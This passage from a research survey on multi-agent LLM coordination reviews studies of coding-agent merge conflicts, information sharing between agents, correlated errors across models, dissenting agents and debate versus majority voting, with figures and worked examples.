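The software rejected bad plans in both versions, so the table shows only the benefit of explaining a rejection. The benefit of the check itself could be larger. The two biggest gains came in the tasks where the robots were least likely to collide, so much of the useful feedback was probably about reach or the order of steps. With only 20 runs per task, the differences for the groceries and the cabinet could be due to chance.

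A separate test shows how much a model can depend on such a check. GPT-4 had to plan collision-free paths for three agents through a grid, and learned after each attempt what was wrong. It succeeded within five attempts in 26 of 30 cases, but needed 2.73 attempts on average. So many of its first plans must have been faulty, although it presumably offered them as solutions.

A collision check calculates its result from positions, so a persuasive message can't change it. The result can still be wrong if the check has wrong information about the scene. When Mandi and colleagues had a real robot arm work with a person, most failures came from a vision system that misidentified objects. But these errors have a different source from the language model's planning errors, so the check can catch mistakes that the model would miss in its own plan. CoBel-World and the confidence gates for debates lack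 this independence. CoBel-World does have the advantage of letting an agent foresee a clash before its partner has announced a plan, while RoCo's check needs a complete plan for every robot.

### Code that merges cleanly and then fails

Software developers have used external conflict detectors for decades. Coding agents that work in parallel usually each have their own copy of a program, and the version-control tool git later combines their changes. If two changes rewrite the same lines and git can't combine them, it reports a merge conflict. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) calls this a textual conflict and distinguishes it from two kinds that git doesn't detect. In a build conflict, the text merges but the merged program doesn't compile. In a semantic conflict, the program compiles but the two changes rest on contradictory assumptions.

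Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example of a semantic conflict. A program looks up prices in a database. One agent speeds it up by keeping a copy of each price in memory, and makes the existing update function delete the copy when it changes a price. Another agent adds a function that changes many prices at once by writing straight to the database. Git merges the two changes without reporting a conflict. If the program has looked up a price of 100 and the new function then lowers it to 80, the next lookup still returns 100.

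Tests can detect this kind of conflict if someone runs them on the merged code. Xia and colleagues measure it as

Δ = number of tests that pass with each change alone but fail with both

At first they counted false conflicts, because they tested each change only on its own task's tests but tested the merged code on both tasks' tests. If one change alone broke a test from the other task, the failure showed up only after merging and looked like a conflict. After they ran the same tests every time, only 1 of 834 runs on pairs of real changes to the Django web framework had a conflict. An external detector can thus give false alarms for reasons unrelated to the agents.

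That figure is weak evidence of how often parallel agents clash, because the pairs came from changes that human developers had already reviewed and accepted, and Xia and colleagues had excluded those with textual conflicts. When they changed a Django function that an agent's code relied on, 97% of runs failed after a clean merge. An accurate message about the finished change prevented the failure in 82% of runs. Agents can therefore often avoid a semantic conflict if they are told exactly what has changed, but the researchers generated the message from a template, so no agent had to notice that one was needed.

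Agents can write incompatible code even when their edits never conflict as text. *CodeCRDT* (2025) has agents edit the same files through software that can always combine their edits. An evaluator agent then uses warnings from a TypeScript code checker to find duplicate declarations, mismatched types and broken references, and either fixes them or flags them for review.

### When a failed merge sends the work back

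Software agents usually repair a clash without discussing it, at least in the systems whose designers describe what happens afterward. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) have a manager agent divide a project among engineer agents. An engineer must fix failing tests before submitting its work. If the manager tries to merge that work and causes a conflict, the same engineer fetches the latest version, resolves the conflict and resubmits. The manager gives structured instructions and the engineers report completion by submitting code, so the agents don't discuss the conflict.

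With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four engineers, this system scored 59.1% on building software libraries, compared with 53.1% for one agent. It also cost about four times as much and took more than twice as long. Since the manager also divided and ordered the work, the comparison doesn't show how much the conflict handling contributed.

Anthropic describes a similar arrangement for a team of Claude agents writing a compiler. An agent claims a task by creating a file with the task's name. If two agents try to claim the same task, git makes the second choose another. Merge conflicts are frequent, and each agent resolves its own. In both systems, one agent can read both versions of the code, and it may learn more from them than from a message.

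Telling an agent that two designs conflict may not be enough for it to resolve the conflict. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had two agents write different parts of the same unit of code. One had instructions to store data as lists and the other as dictionaries, so their parts often didn't fit together. Before the parts were merged, a program checked the structure of the code for such mismatches. Of the cases it flagged, 75% later failed, and it flagged 63% of all failures. When the agents had only the names and inputs of the functions, 97% of the flagged cases failed, but most combinations failed under those conditions, so random flags would often have been right too.

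Chacón Sartori then gave both agents' code to a third agent to merge. Adding the detector's report made no difference on average. Giving the agent the full specification instead raised the share of tests passed to 89%, about the same as for a single agent with that specification. The report showed that one part used lists and the other dictionaries, but the merging agent also needed to be told which one the rest of the program required. RoCo's feedback probably helped more because the robots already had their goal and could change the plan accordingly.

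### What messages between coding agents achieve

Two benchmarks test whether coding agents avoid clashes if they can write to each other at any time. Conflicts don't trigger the messages in either benchmark. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two agents add different features to the same program. Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, but didn't significantly raise the share of tasks in which both features worked. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks as pairs, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features.

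Runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn had merge conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other runs. In one failed case, the agents avoided a textual clash by dividing up the lines of a file, but they never discussed which parameter values their code should use. Of 50 failures the researchers examined by hand, 42% occurred because an agent ignored what its partner had clearly said it was doing, and 32% because an agent didn't keep a commitment.

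Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, ran a similar test with newer models. In some of their tasks, the two agents have to change the same code in different ways. For instance, one has to make a sorting function ignore capital letters and the other has to make it sort in descending order. In other tasks, the agents write separate parts that must work together. The table shows how often the final program met both requirements with Claude Opus 4.8:

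| Arrangement | Same code (%) | Parts that must fit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62 | 86 |
| Two agents unaware of each other | 16 | 57 |
| Two agents that know of each other but can't talk | 26 | 60 |
| Free messages | 20 | 63 |
| Messages at set checkpoints | 22 | 71 |
| Messages, and each agent knows the other's task | 56 | 83 |
| Second agent starts from the first one's finished code | 54 | 77 |

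With only 50 tasks of the first kind and 35 of the second, the small differences in the middle of the table could be chance. Six combinations of open models and agent software, tested on 155 tasks, gained modestly but more reliably from messages. On tasks involving the same code, the average rose from 19% to 24% with free messages and 27% with checkpoints.

The agents usually discussed the right part of the program. But recipients never read about a third of the messages, and they read only 21% to 23% before making their first edit. Knowing the other agent's task reduced merge conflicts from 67% to 18% of runs, largely because the agents then agreed on who would change the disputed code. In 15% of these conversations, one agent did all the work and the other withdrew.

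Different kinds of failure also need different detectors. On tasks involving the same code, in 58% of failures the two changes each passed their own tests but couldn't be combined, and git reported a conflict in 98% of these cases. On tasks whose parts had to fit together, in 53% of failures the changes merged cleanly but didn't match in a name, a function's inputs or the form of the data. A trigger based on git conflicts would fire for nearly all of the first kind and none of the second. To detect the second kind, the system would have to test the merged code.

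Both benchmarks merge the code only after the agents have finished. Neither tests the equivalent of RoCo's feedback, in which a failed merge or test would go back to both agents and start a discussion.

### Warnings that arrive after the edit

Another option is to warn an agent as soon as a teammate edits something it depends on. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, compared such warnings with no coordination and with a planner that assigns agents separate files and sets the merge order in advance. Across nine simulated scenarios, there were 13 merge conflicts without coordination, 12 with warnings and none with planning. The final code worked in one scenario without coordination, four with warnings and all nine with planning. Warnings were as good as planning when the agents worked one after another, but when they worked at the same time, the warning came after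 the conflicting edit.

In a live test, one agent changed an invoice field from dollars to cents while another wrote code that read it. With Claude Opus 4.8, none of 15 runs worked when the agents had no coordination or only a warning, and all 15 worked when they had the planner. The comparison favored the planner, because agents using it were given the exact change, while agents given a warning learned only that a teammate might be editing a file. Xia and colleagues' result suggests that a more specific warning would have helped. Muku also built the planner and listed by hand the files that each task would change.

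*Claim Plane* (2026) also looks for conflicts before any code exists. Each agent declares the change it intends to make, and software checks whether two agents claim incompatible rights over the same part of a program before accepting their edits. This check depends on what the agents declare. In the price example, the two agents change different functions, so comparing those functions would find no overlap. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) proposes that agents also declare their assumptions. The agent adding the bulk update would then have to state that every lookup reads the database, an assumption that the other agent's change makes false.

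## What a disagreement trigger misses

In the price example, two coding agents relied on contradictory assumptions that neither had stated. Agents can also benefit from talking when they don't contradict each other, even in unstated assumptions. Each may have only part of the information needed to answer a question, or they may all have made the same mistake.

### Two agents with half the facts each

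Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe two agents that have to estimate the probability that a delivery of connectors matches a customer's order. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. The order and the delivery are each equally likely to be type A or type B, independently of each other.

If the first agent has an order for A, it knows that the delivery is A half the time, so it reports 50%. It would also report 50% for an order for B. The second agent reasons the same way from the delivery:

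| Ordered | Delivered | First agent's report | Second agent's report | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| A | B | 50% | 50% | No |
| B | A | 50% | 50% | No |
| B | B | 50% | 50% | Yes |

Both reports are correct given what each agent knows, and they are the same in every row, so a trigger that compares them never fires. Averaging them gives 50% again. But if either agent tells the other its connector type, the other then knows the answer.

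Chu and Shen measure the difference by logarithmic loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened:

loss with the two reports = −ln 0.5 = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

loss with the two connector types = −ln 1 = 0

A gate with a confidence threshold would open a conversation here, because 50% confidence is low. It would stop helping if there were more types of connector. With 20 equally likely types, each agent would put the chance of a match at 5% and answer "no match" with 95% confidence. The agents would confidently agree, so the gate would stay closed, and they would be wrong on about one order in 20.

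A better test would resemble the one CORE used for doubtful beliefs. The first agent could work out its answer twice, once for each type that might have arrived. Because the two answers differ, the missing fact matters, and the agent should ask for it whatever the other agent's estimate is. This works only if the agent realises that someone else has the fact.

### Sufficiency, selection and utilization

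A disagreement trigger can start a conversation, but the messages must also contain the right information. Chu and Shen distinguish three requirements: the message format must be able to carry what the decision needs (sufficiency), the sender must pick out the relevant evidence (selection), and the recipient must use it correctly (utilization). Their main tests used two small Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters.

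Probabilities alone are sometimes sufficient. In one task, three agents each read a sensor that is right 70% of the time and estimate the probability that a machine is faulty. The sensors err independently, so software can combine the n reports Pᵢ without seeing the readings:

logit P = Σᵢ logit Pᵢ − (n − 1) logit P₀

Here logit x = ln(x/(1 − x)), and P₀ is the probability based on the information that all the agents share. The rule includes P₀ to avoid counting that information several times. If P₀ is 50% and all three agents report 70%, the combined probability is 93%. For both Qwen models, this rule gave the correct probability for all 32 patterns of readings.

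In a fuller version of the connector task, the delivery also had to meet the order's requirements for capacity and temperature. Combining the probabilities with the same rule gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that received the specifications got all 60 right. Only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible, so always answering "incompatible" would score about as well as the combined probabilities. Both Qwen models had reported their own probabilities exactly, so the errors came from the format of the messages.

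To test selection, Chu and Shen gave one agent an error code and another a manual with 16 or 64 entries, each of which determined whether a machine needed service. Messages were limited to 64 tokens in total. When the manual's entries were sent in order up to the limit, without a request, the final answer was right in 74 of 100 cases. When the first agent sent its code and the second replied with the matching entry, all 100 were right. Asking first took three model calls instead of one and, with the larger model, about 2.6 times as many tokens in total. A more compact encoding of the manual made asking unnecessary because the whole manual then fit in the message.

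The compact table still fitted with 1,024 entries and a higher limit, but the model that received it answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It got all 25 right when it could reason for longer. Asking can also fail, as when Gemma, a small Google model, left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges.

Chu and Shen also cite HiddenBench, a benchmark that divides the facts needed for a decision among the agents in a group. Across 15 models, groups reached 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for a single agent given all the facts. Even when agents have a reason to talk, they may not mention the facts that matter.

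### How often three agents make the same mistake

Agents can also agree because they share an error. Suppose three agents each get 20% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8% of questions. If wrong agents choose at random among the three wrong options, they all pick the same one in a ninth of those cases, or about one question in 1,000.

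Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gives a formula for correlated errors. It assumes that some questions are harder for every agent and that one wrong option is especially tempting. For three agents,

P(same wrong answer) = s³ × e × (ek + 1)/(k + 1) × (ek + 2)/(k + 2), with k = 1/ρ − 1

where e is the error rate, ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors and s is the chance that a wrong agent picks the tempting option. With e = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, all three agents are wrong on 8.8% of questions. If s is 0.8, they give the same wrong answer on 4.5%:

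| Outcome per 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 512 | 672 |
| All three give the same wrong answer | 1 | 45 |
| Answers differ, so a debate opens | 487 | 283 |

Each agent is right 80% of the time in both columns. Correlation reduces the number of debates by about two fifths, so the system uses less compute and appears more reliable, but the share of unanimous answers that are wrong rises from 0.2% to 6.3%.

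### Measurements of shared errors

These values of ρ and s are realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, using hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured this for GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku, though on only 15 questions that both got wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) measured it for three models that answer questions about images.

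| Models | Same wrong option (%) | Expected by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 71 models on the Helm leaderboard | 60 | 33 |
| 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard | 42 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku | 67 | 31 |
| Three models, questions about images | 64–74 | 26–27 |

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a disagreement trigger may miss a larger share of them.

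Larger panels don't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine models gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so not all 29 are clear errors.

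How often models agree on a wrong answer also depends on the task. In Liu's tests, four models gave the same wrong answer to 0.4% of competition mathematics problems in MATH-500, 3.0% of graduate science questions and 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options. Wrong answers are more likely to match on multiple-choice questions because there are only a few to choose from, whereas a wrong calculation can produce almost any number. The MMLU-Pro figure is probably too high, because Liu's panel scored only 45.8% on that benchmark even though it included Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Chen (2026) measured at 85.0% by itself in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*

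Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500 and found that every model failed on the same 5.2% of the problems. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so pairwise correlations can underestimate how often a large group fails together. Some of these failures would still trigger a debate, because the models could give different wrong answers.

### An agent with orders to disagree

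One remedy is to have an agent object when nobody else does. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Silence is Not Consensus* with teams of agents playing medical specialists. They call it silent agreement when a team settles on a diagnosis without meaningful discussion, critique or verification. Two existing systems reached silent agreement on 61% to 89% of hard questions from two medical benchmarks. In one example, the agents began with different answers and then said nothing more. Comparing their first answers would have revealed the conflict, but a trigger can only start a discussion and can't make the agents contribute to it.

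Whether the team stayed silent was only loosely related to whether its answer was wrong. In one of the two systems, silent cases made up 64.0% of the MedQA questions and 61.9% of the wrong answers, so the team was slightly more accurate when it stayed silent. In the other three comparisons, silent cases made up a larger share of the wrong answers than of the questions, by 2 to 7 percentage points.

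The dissenter, which Wang and colleagues call the Catfish Agent, looks for weak reasoning and overlooked diagnoses. It asks gentle questions when a team converges on thin evidence and objects forcefully when agreement is quick and uncritical. In one published case, a team was choosing between two drugs for a patient with kidney disease. The Catfish Agent, acting as a kidney specialist, pointed out that neither drug directly addressed the patient's high blood pressure. It suggested adding amlodipine, and the team agreed.

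In a test with GPT-4o on hard MedQA questions, the dissenter raised accuracy from 36% to 50%. In medium-difficulty cases, silent agreement fell from 61.8% to 17.1%. The discussion in those cases continues until two challenges in a row fail to produce real disagreement, or until it reaches a limit. A team that was right from the start therefore also spends computation answering objections.

A dissenter has an advantage on the hard questions because the team gets 64% of them wrong, so most objections to its answers are justified. Suppose the gain of 14 answers per hundred came from correcting 20 wrong answers and changing 6 right answers to wrong ones. The dissenter would then have corrected 31% of the team's wrong answers and made 17% of its right ones wrong. At the same rates, a team that gets 90 questions out of 100 right would gain 3 answers and lose 15.

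Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, counted overturned answers of both kinds. They had Qwen3 8B answer each MedQA question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. The researchers then challenged the unanimous answers in four ways and counted an answer as overturned if the new majority no longer supported it:

| Challenge | Wrong answers overturned (%) | Right answers overturned (%) |
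|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate prompt, no documents | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Devil's advocate prompt, unrelated documents | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Devil's advocate prompt, counter-evidence | 14.0 | 4.2 |
| Neutral prompt, counter-evidence | 12.0 | 3.6 |

Asking the model to doubt itself achieved nothing, though a more forceful prompt might have had more effect, since this one told the model to change its answer only if the evidence warranted it. The difference came from new evidence, which the system found by searching for documents that might contradict the consensus.

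Even then, the challenge overturned 14 wrong answers and about 27 right ones. Some of the 14 may have changed to another wrong answer, so adopting the new majority would have meant a net loss of at least 13 correct answers. The challenge left the other 86 of the 100 shared errors in place, so at most 14 were missed conflicts for this kind of exchange.

An overturned answer is more useful as a warning that the original may have been wrong. Of the 41 answers that changed, 34% had been wrong, compared with 13% of all the unanimous answers. The other 27 had been right. The challenge took a median of 114 seconds per question, while producing the original answers took 72. With Llama 3.1 8B, the challenge was less selective and overturned as many as 28.3% of the correct unanimous answers on one benchmark.

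The same study combined this warning with a check on whether the reasons behind the eight answers supported one another. Using both, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0%, down from 13.4%. A clinician would have had to answer the other 45%.

### Models from different developers

Using different models lowers the correlation between their errors. Liu measured a correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. For numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of 0.906 within a model and 0.591 between models, with no clear difference between same-family pairs and others. Most of the benefit may therefore come from adding a second model, even one from the same family. This fits ReConcile's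 drop in accuracy when copies of ChatGPT replaced its mixed panel.

Models from different developers can still make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

A lower correlation also prevents fewer shared errors than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that two models both accept a false claim as

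p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims. If both rates are 20%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the second model comes from another developer but has an error rate of 25%, the result is 9.5%, and almost nothing remains of the gain.

Gorbett and colleagues found about the same thing in 15 open models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

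Diversity among models has other drawbacks. Models that err on different questions disagree more often, so a trigger starts more debates. Weaker models can also outvote a strong one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

### Random audits of unanimous answers

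A designer can learn how far to trust agreement by having people check a random sample of unanimous answers. For *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound, researchers sampled 200 cases in which two language models had labelled the reasoning errors identically, and had humans review them. The two human annotators agreed with each other on the position of the errors more than 95% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that the models' agreement was reliable, though consistency between the humans doesn't by itself show that the models were right.

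On MedQA, 13.4% of Qwen3 8B's unanimous answers were wrong, so a reviewer checking them would find about one error in every seven or eight. A sample of 200 is enough to estimate that rate to within about 5 percentage points. A reviewer who finds no errors in 59 checks can rule out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence. The designer has to repeat these checks for each kind of question because error rates differ so much. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level medical questions, 79.0% of the same model's unanimous answers were wrong.

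An audit that checks 5% of unanimous answers leaves about 95% of the shared errors in place. Gorbett and colleagues tried to choose better cases to check by training a detector on the models' internal activity. Depending on the dataset, 5% to 18% of the claims that two probes accepted were false, compared with 31% to 48% of the tenth that the detector ranked as most suspicious. More than half of its warnings were still false alarms, and it performed much worse on datasets it had not seen in training. It also needs access to the models' internals, which most commercial models don't offer.

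Another language model is a poor substitute for the human reviewer, since it may share the error. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate less accurate models, because they accept wrong answers that match their own.

Reference answers can be wrong too. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks* found 134 questions, 8.9% of an image benchmark, on which all usable model answers agreed with each other but contradicted the answer key. The models may have shared a mistake, or the key may be wrong. An auditor who trusts a faulty key will mark a correct unanimous answer as an error, so someone has to look at the image before overturning the models' answer.

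## Experiments on why agents change their answers

An agent may change its answer during a disagreement because it read a better argument or because it was outnumbered. Its answer may also be unstable, so that the agent would have changed it if simply asked again. A transcript can look much the same in all three cases, so researchers have designed experiments to tell them apart.

### A model in which talking changes nothing on average

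*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) starts from a simple model of an agent that keeps a running total for each answer. The totals work as in the account of ReConcile's confidence scores, except that every opinion counts as 1, including the agent's own. The agent's belief in an answer is that answer's total divided by S, the sum of all the totals. The agent chooses its answer at random, giving each one with a probability equal to its belief in it.

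Suppose an agent's belief in the right answer is p, and it counts n answers from agents whose beliefs also average p. On average, np of those answers will be right, so

expected new belief = (Sp + np) / (S + n) = p

Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale because its expected next value equals its present value, whatever has happened so far. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which rises and falls, though the gambler can't expect to gain or lose by continuing to play.

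Take three agents, each with a total of 2 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Each believes the right answer with a probability of 2/3. After one round, their beliefs depend on how many of them happened to answer correctly:

| Right answers in the first round | Probability | Each agent's new belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/27 | 2/6 |
| 1 | 6/27 | 3/6 |
| 2 | 12/27 | 4/6 |
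| 3 | 8/27 | 5/6 |

Weighted by their probabilities, the new beliefs still average exactly 2/3, but the group's vote becomes less accurate. The probability that a majority is right is 20/27, or 74.1%, before the agents talk, and 72.4% if they vote again after the round. This is because all three agents have now been influenced by the same first answers, and if those were mostly wrong, all three lean toward the wrong answer.

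When agents vote without talking, a small advantage for the right answer grows with the number of voters. If each agent has a 60% chance of being right and they answer independently, a vote among 5 is right 68% of the time and a vote among 25 is right 85% of the time. But if a wrong answer is the most likely one, adding voters makes the vote less likely to be right.

The model's main assumption is that agents count answers and ignore reasons. In the model, a flawless proof moves a listener as much as a wrong answer given without reasons. The theorem therefore can't show that arguments have no effect, because it assumes they have none. It describes what to expect from agents that only count answers, which gives experiments a baseline.

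The equation also requires that the agents an agent listens to have, on average, the same belief as that agent. Identical agents that all hear each other meet this condition. Agents arranged in a line or a ring may not, because some hear a right answer before others do. A mixture of strong and weak agents may also fail to meet it, since the weak agent's belief should improve while the strong agent's gets worse. Choi and colleagues prove that the group's pooled belief is still a martingale if everyone hears everyone and each agent's totals add up to the same number.

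### Voting and debate compared by task

Choi and colleagues then had five copies of a small model either vote at once or debate first. These are the results for debates of two rounds in which every agent read all the others:

| % correct | Qwen2.5 7B, vote | Qwen2.5 7B, debate | Llama 3.1 8B, vote | Llama 3.1 8B, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 94.0 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
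| Professional medicine | 79.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| Formal logic | 54.0 | 55.6 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 80.3 | 80.3 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 83.0 | 85.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| HH-RLHF (the better of two responses) | 48.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |

Voting has a large lead on the two tasks that involve calculation, where agents that reach the right answer agree with each other and those that make mistakes get different answers. On the other five, debate averages 1.3 points more than voting with Qwen and 1.4 points less with Llama. Each of these tests has between 126 and 300 questions, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The abstract's claim that voting accounts for most of the gains from debate is fair, but the table gives no strong reason to prefer voting for questions of knowledge or judgment.

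More rounds usually didn't help. Qwen's average over the seven tasks fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. Choi and colleagues cite *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), which compared rules for reaching a group decision and also found that more rounds of debate lowered performance.

To test the martingale directly, they plotted the agents' average accuracy from round 1 to round 5 and described the lines as essentially flat. Most are, although Qwen's accuracy on formal logic dropped from 49.4% to 40.5%. However, the plot apparently begins after the agents have read each other's answers once, and the largest change seems to come before that. A single Qwen agent scored 81.4% on arithmetic, while the average agent in round 1 scored 54.0%, a drop that a martingale wouldn't produce.

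Unfinished answers might explain part of the drop in accuracy. The models could write at most 512 tokens and had to put their final answer at the end, so a long response could be cut off before it reached the answer. In round 2, the average Qwen agent was right on 49% of the arithmetic questions, but the group's vote was right on 76%. If the agents had persuaded each other to adopt the same wrong answers, the vote's accuracy should have fallen about as much as the individual agents' accuracy. Missing answers, or wrong answers that differed from one another, would explain the gap better.

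Whether voting or debate scores higher can depend on how software extracts the final answers. On GSM8K, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7% when Choi and colleagues required a fixed format for the final answer. With the extraction method that Du and colleagues had used, voting scored 67.0% and debate 75.3%. Some of the early evidence for debate may therefore reflect cleaner formatting of answers in later rounds.

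The results with stronger models were similar. After a round of debate, three GPT-4 agents scored within one point of what they scored by voting on all four tasks. With Qwen2.5 32B, voting beat or tied every form of debate on both tasks tested. Agents told to play different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, scored slightly higher with debate than with voting on professional medicine (84.2% against 82.4%) but much lower on GSM8K (80.3% against 93.7%).

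If agents only count how many others give each answer, debate needs outside help to move toward the correct one. Choi and colleagues used the answer key to freeze an agent's answer as soon as it was right, which raised the seven-task average after five rounds from 70.8% to 82.9%. They also tried two versions that don't need the key. In one, agents kept an answer that matched the majority, and in the other, they switched to the majority's answer 30% of the time. These scored 75.2% and 75.8%, better than ordinary debate but below the 76.9% from voting before any debate.

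### Flips in teams of unequal models

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested teams of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the much weaker Mistral 7B. The teams voted, debated for two rounds and voted again. Each score is an average over five samples of 100 questions:

| Vote before → after debate, % correct | CommonsenseQA | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K |
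|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

All ten teams in the study did worse on CommonsenseQA after debating, and seven did worse on MMLU, but six improved on GSM8K. Many of the changes are smaller than the margins of error, but Llama agents paired with a Mistral agent lost 7 to 8 points on every task. Mixing models gives agents more to disagree about, but it also exposes the better agents to bad arguments.

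Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. This is weaker evidence of harm than it may seem, because a team that starts mostly right has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. The drop in the accuracy of the team's vote after debate is better evidence.

Wynn and colleagues also counted how many teammates had agreed with an agent before it changed its answer. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no teammate shared it, and less likely as more teammates agreed. This could be due to pressure from the majority or, more simply, to the difficulty of the questions. Questions on which an agent stands alone tend to be ones it finds hard, and it might change its answer to them even without that pressure.

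The agents were then told that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers. Survey researchers had found that small payments reduce partisan bias in people's answers to factual questions about politics. The instruction did not significantly reduce the agents' flips from right to wrong answers, and in many cases the flips became more common. The agents received no actual payment or training signal, so the experiment tested only the effect of the wording.

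### Logic puzzles, where debate helped

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) reports the most favourable results. Its agents solve puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. In one four-player puzzle with a single spy, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says that exactly one of those two is truthful. In the solution, Rachel and Violet are knights, Olivia is a knave, and the fourth player, Peter, is the spy.

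Each agent first assigns a role to every player. The agents then discuss one player at a time, and after each discussion they may revise that player's role. Finally, the software takes a vote on each role, and a supervisor model such as GPT-5 breaks ties. A solution counts only if every role is right:

| % of puzzles solved | 4 players | 6 players | 8 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group, before debate | 17.3 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
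| Group, after debate | 69.3 | 46.7 | 36.0 |
| Average agent, before debate | 35.3 | 27.1 | 22.7 |
| Average agent, after debate | 77.1 | 55.6 | 44.9 |

Measuring from the group's first score overstates the gain from debate, because that score is half the average agent's score or less. It is probably that low because voting on each role separately can combine pieces of different solutions that contradict each other. The individual agents' gains of 22 to 42 points are a better measure, and they are still large. But the procedure also has every agent go through the puzzle again, player by player, and no setting in the study has an agent do that alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the other agents.

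Wu and colleagues found that agents strongly resisted leaving a majority, whether it was right or wrong. Agents that started a discussion in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Agents that started in a wrong majority usually stayed wrong, though better models were less likely to stay with the group. Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite recovered in only 3.6% of cases in one of its teams.

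When the agents disagreed at first, with no clear majority among their role assignments, the share of roles they eventually got right was 8.5 percentage points higher, after adjusting for their initial accuracy and several other factors. The agents also agreed less during the debate. One explanation is that a good argument persuades agents more easily when there is no majority against it. Teams that mixed strong models also did modestly better, but variety didn't make up for weak models. Going through the puzzle more times, showing confidence scores and changing the order of discussion had no significant effect.

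Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, rated the soundness of the arguments. Agents that followed highly rated arguments were right more than 90% of the time, while those that didn't were, in most cases, right less than 55% of the time. This suggests that reasons matter in a way the counting model leaves out. However, a judge that can solve the puzzle may rate arguments highly because they lead to the right answer, in which case agents that follow them would be right almost by definition.

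### Asking again without showing anyone else's answer

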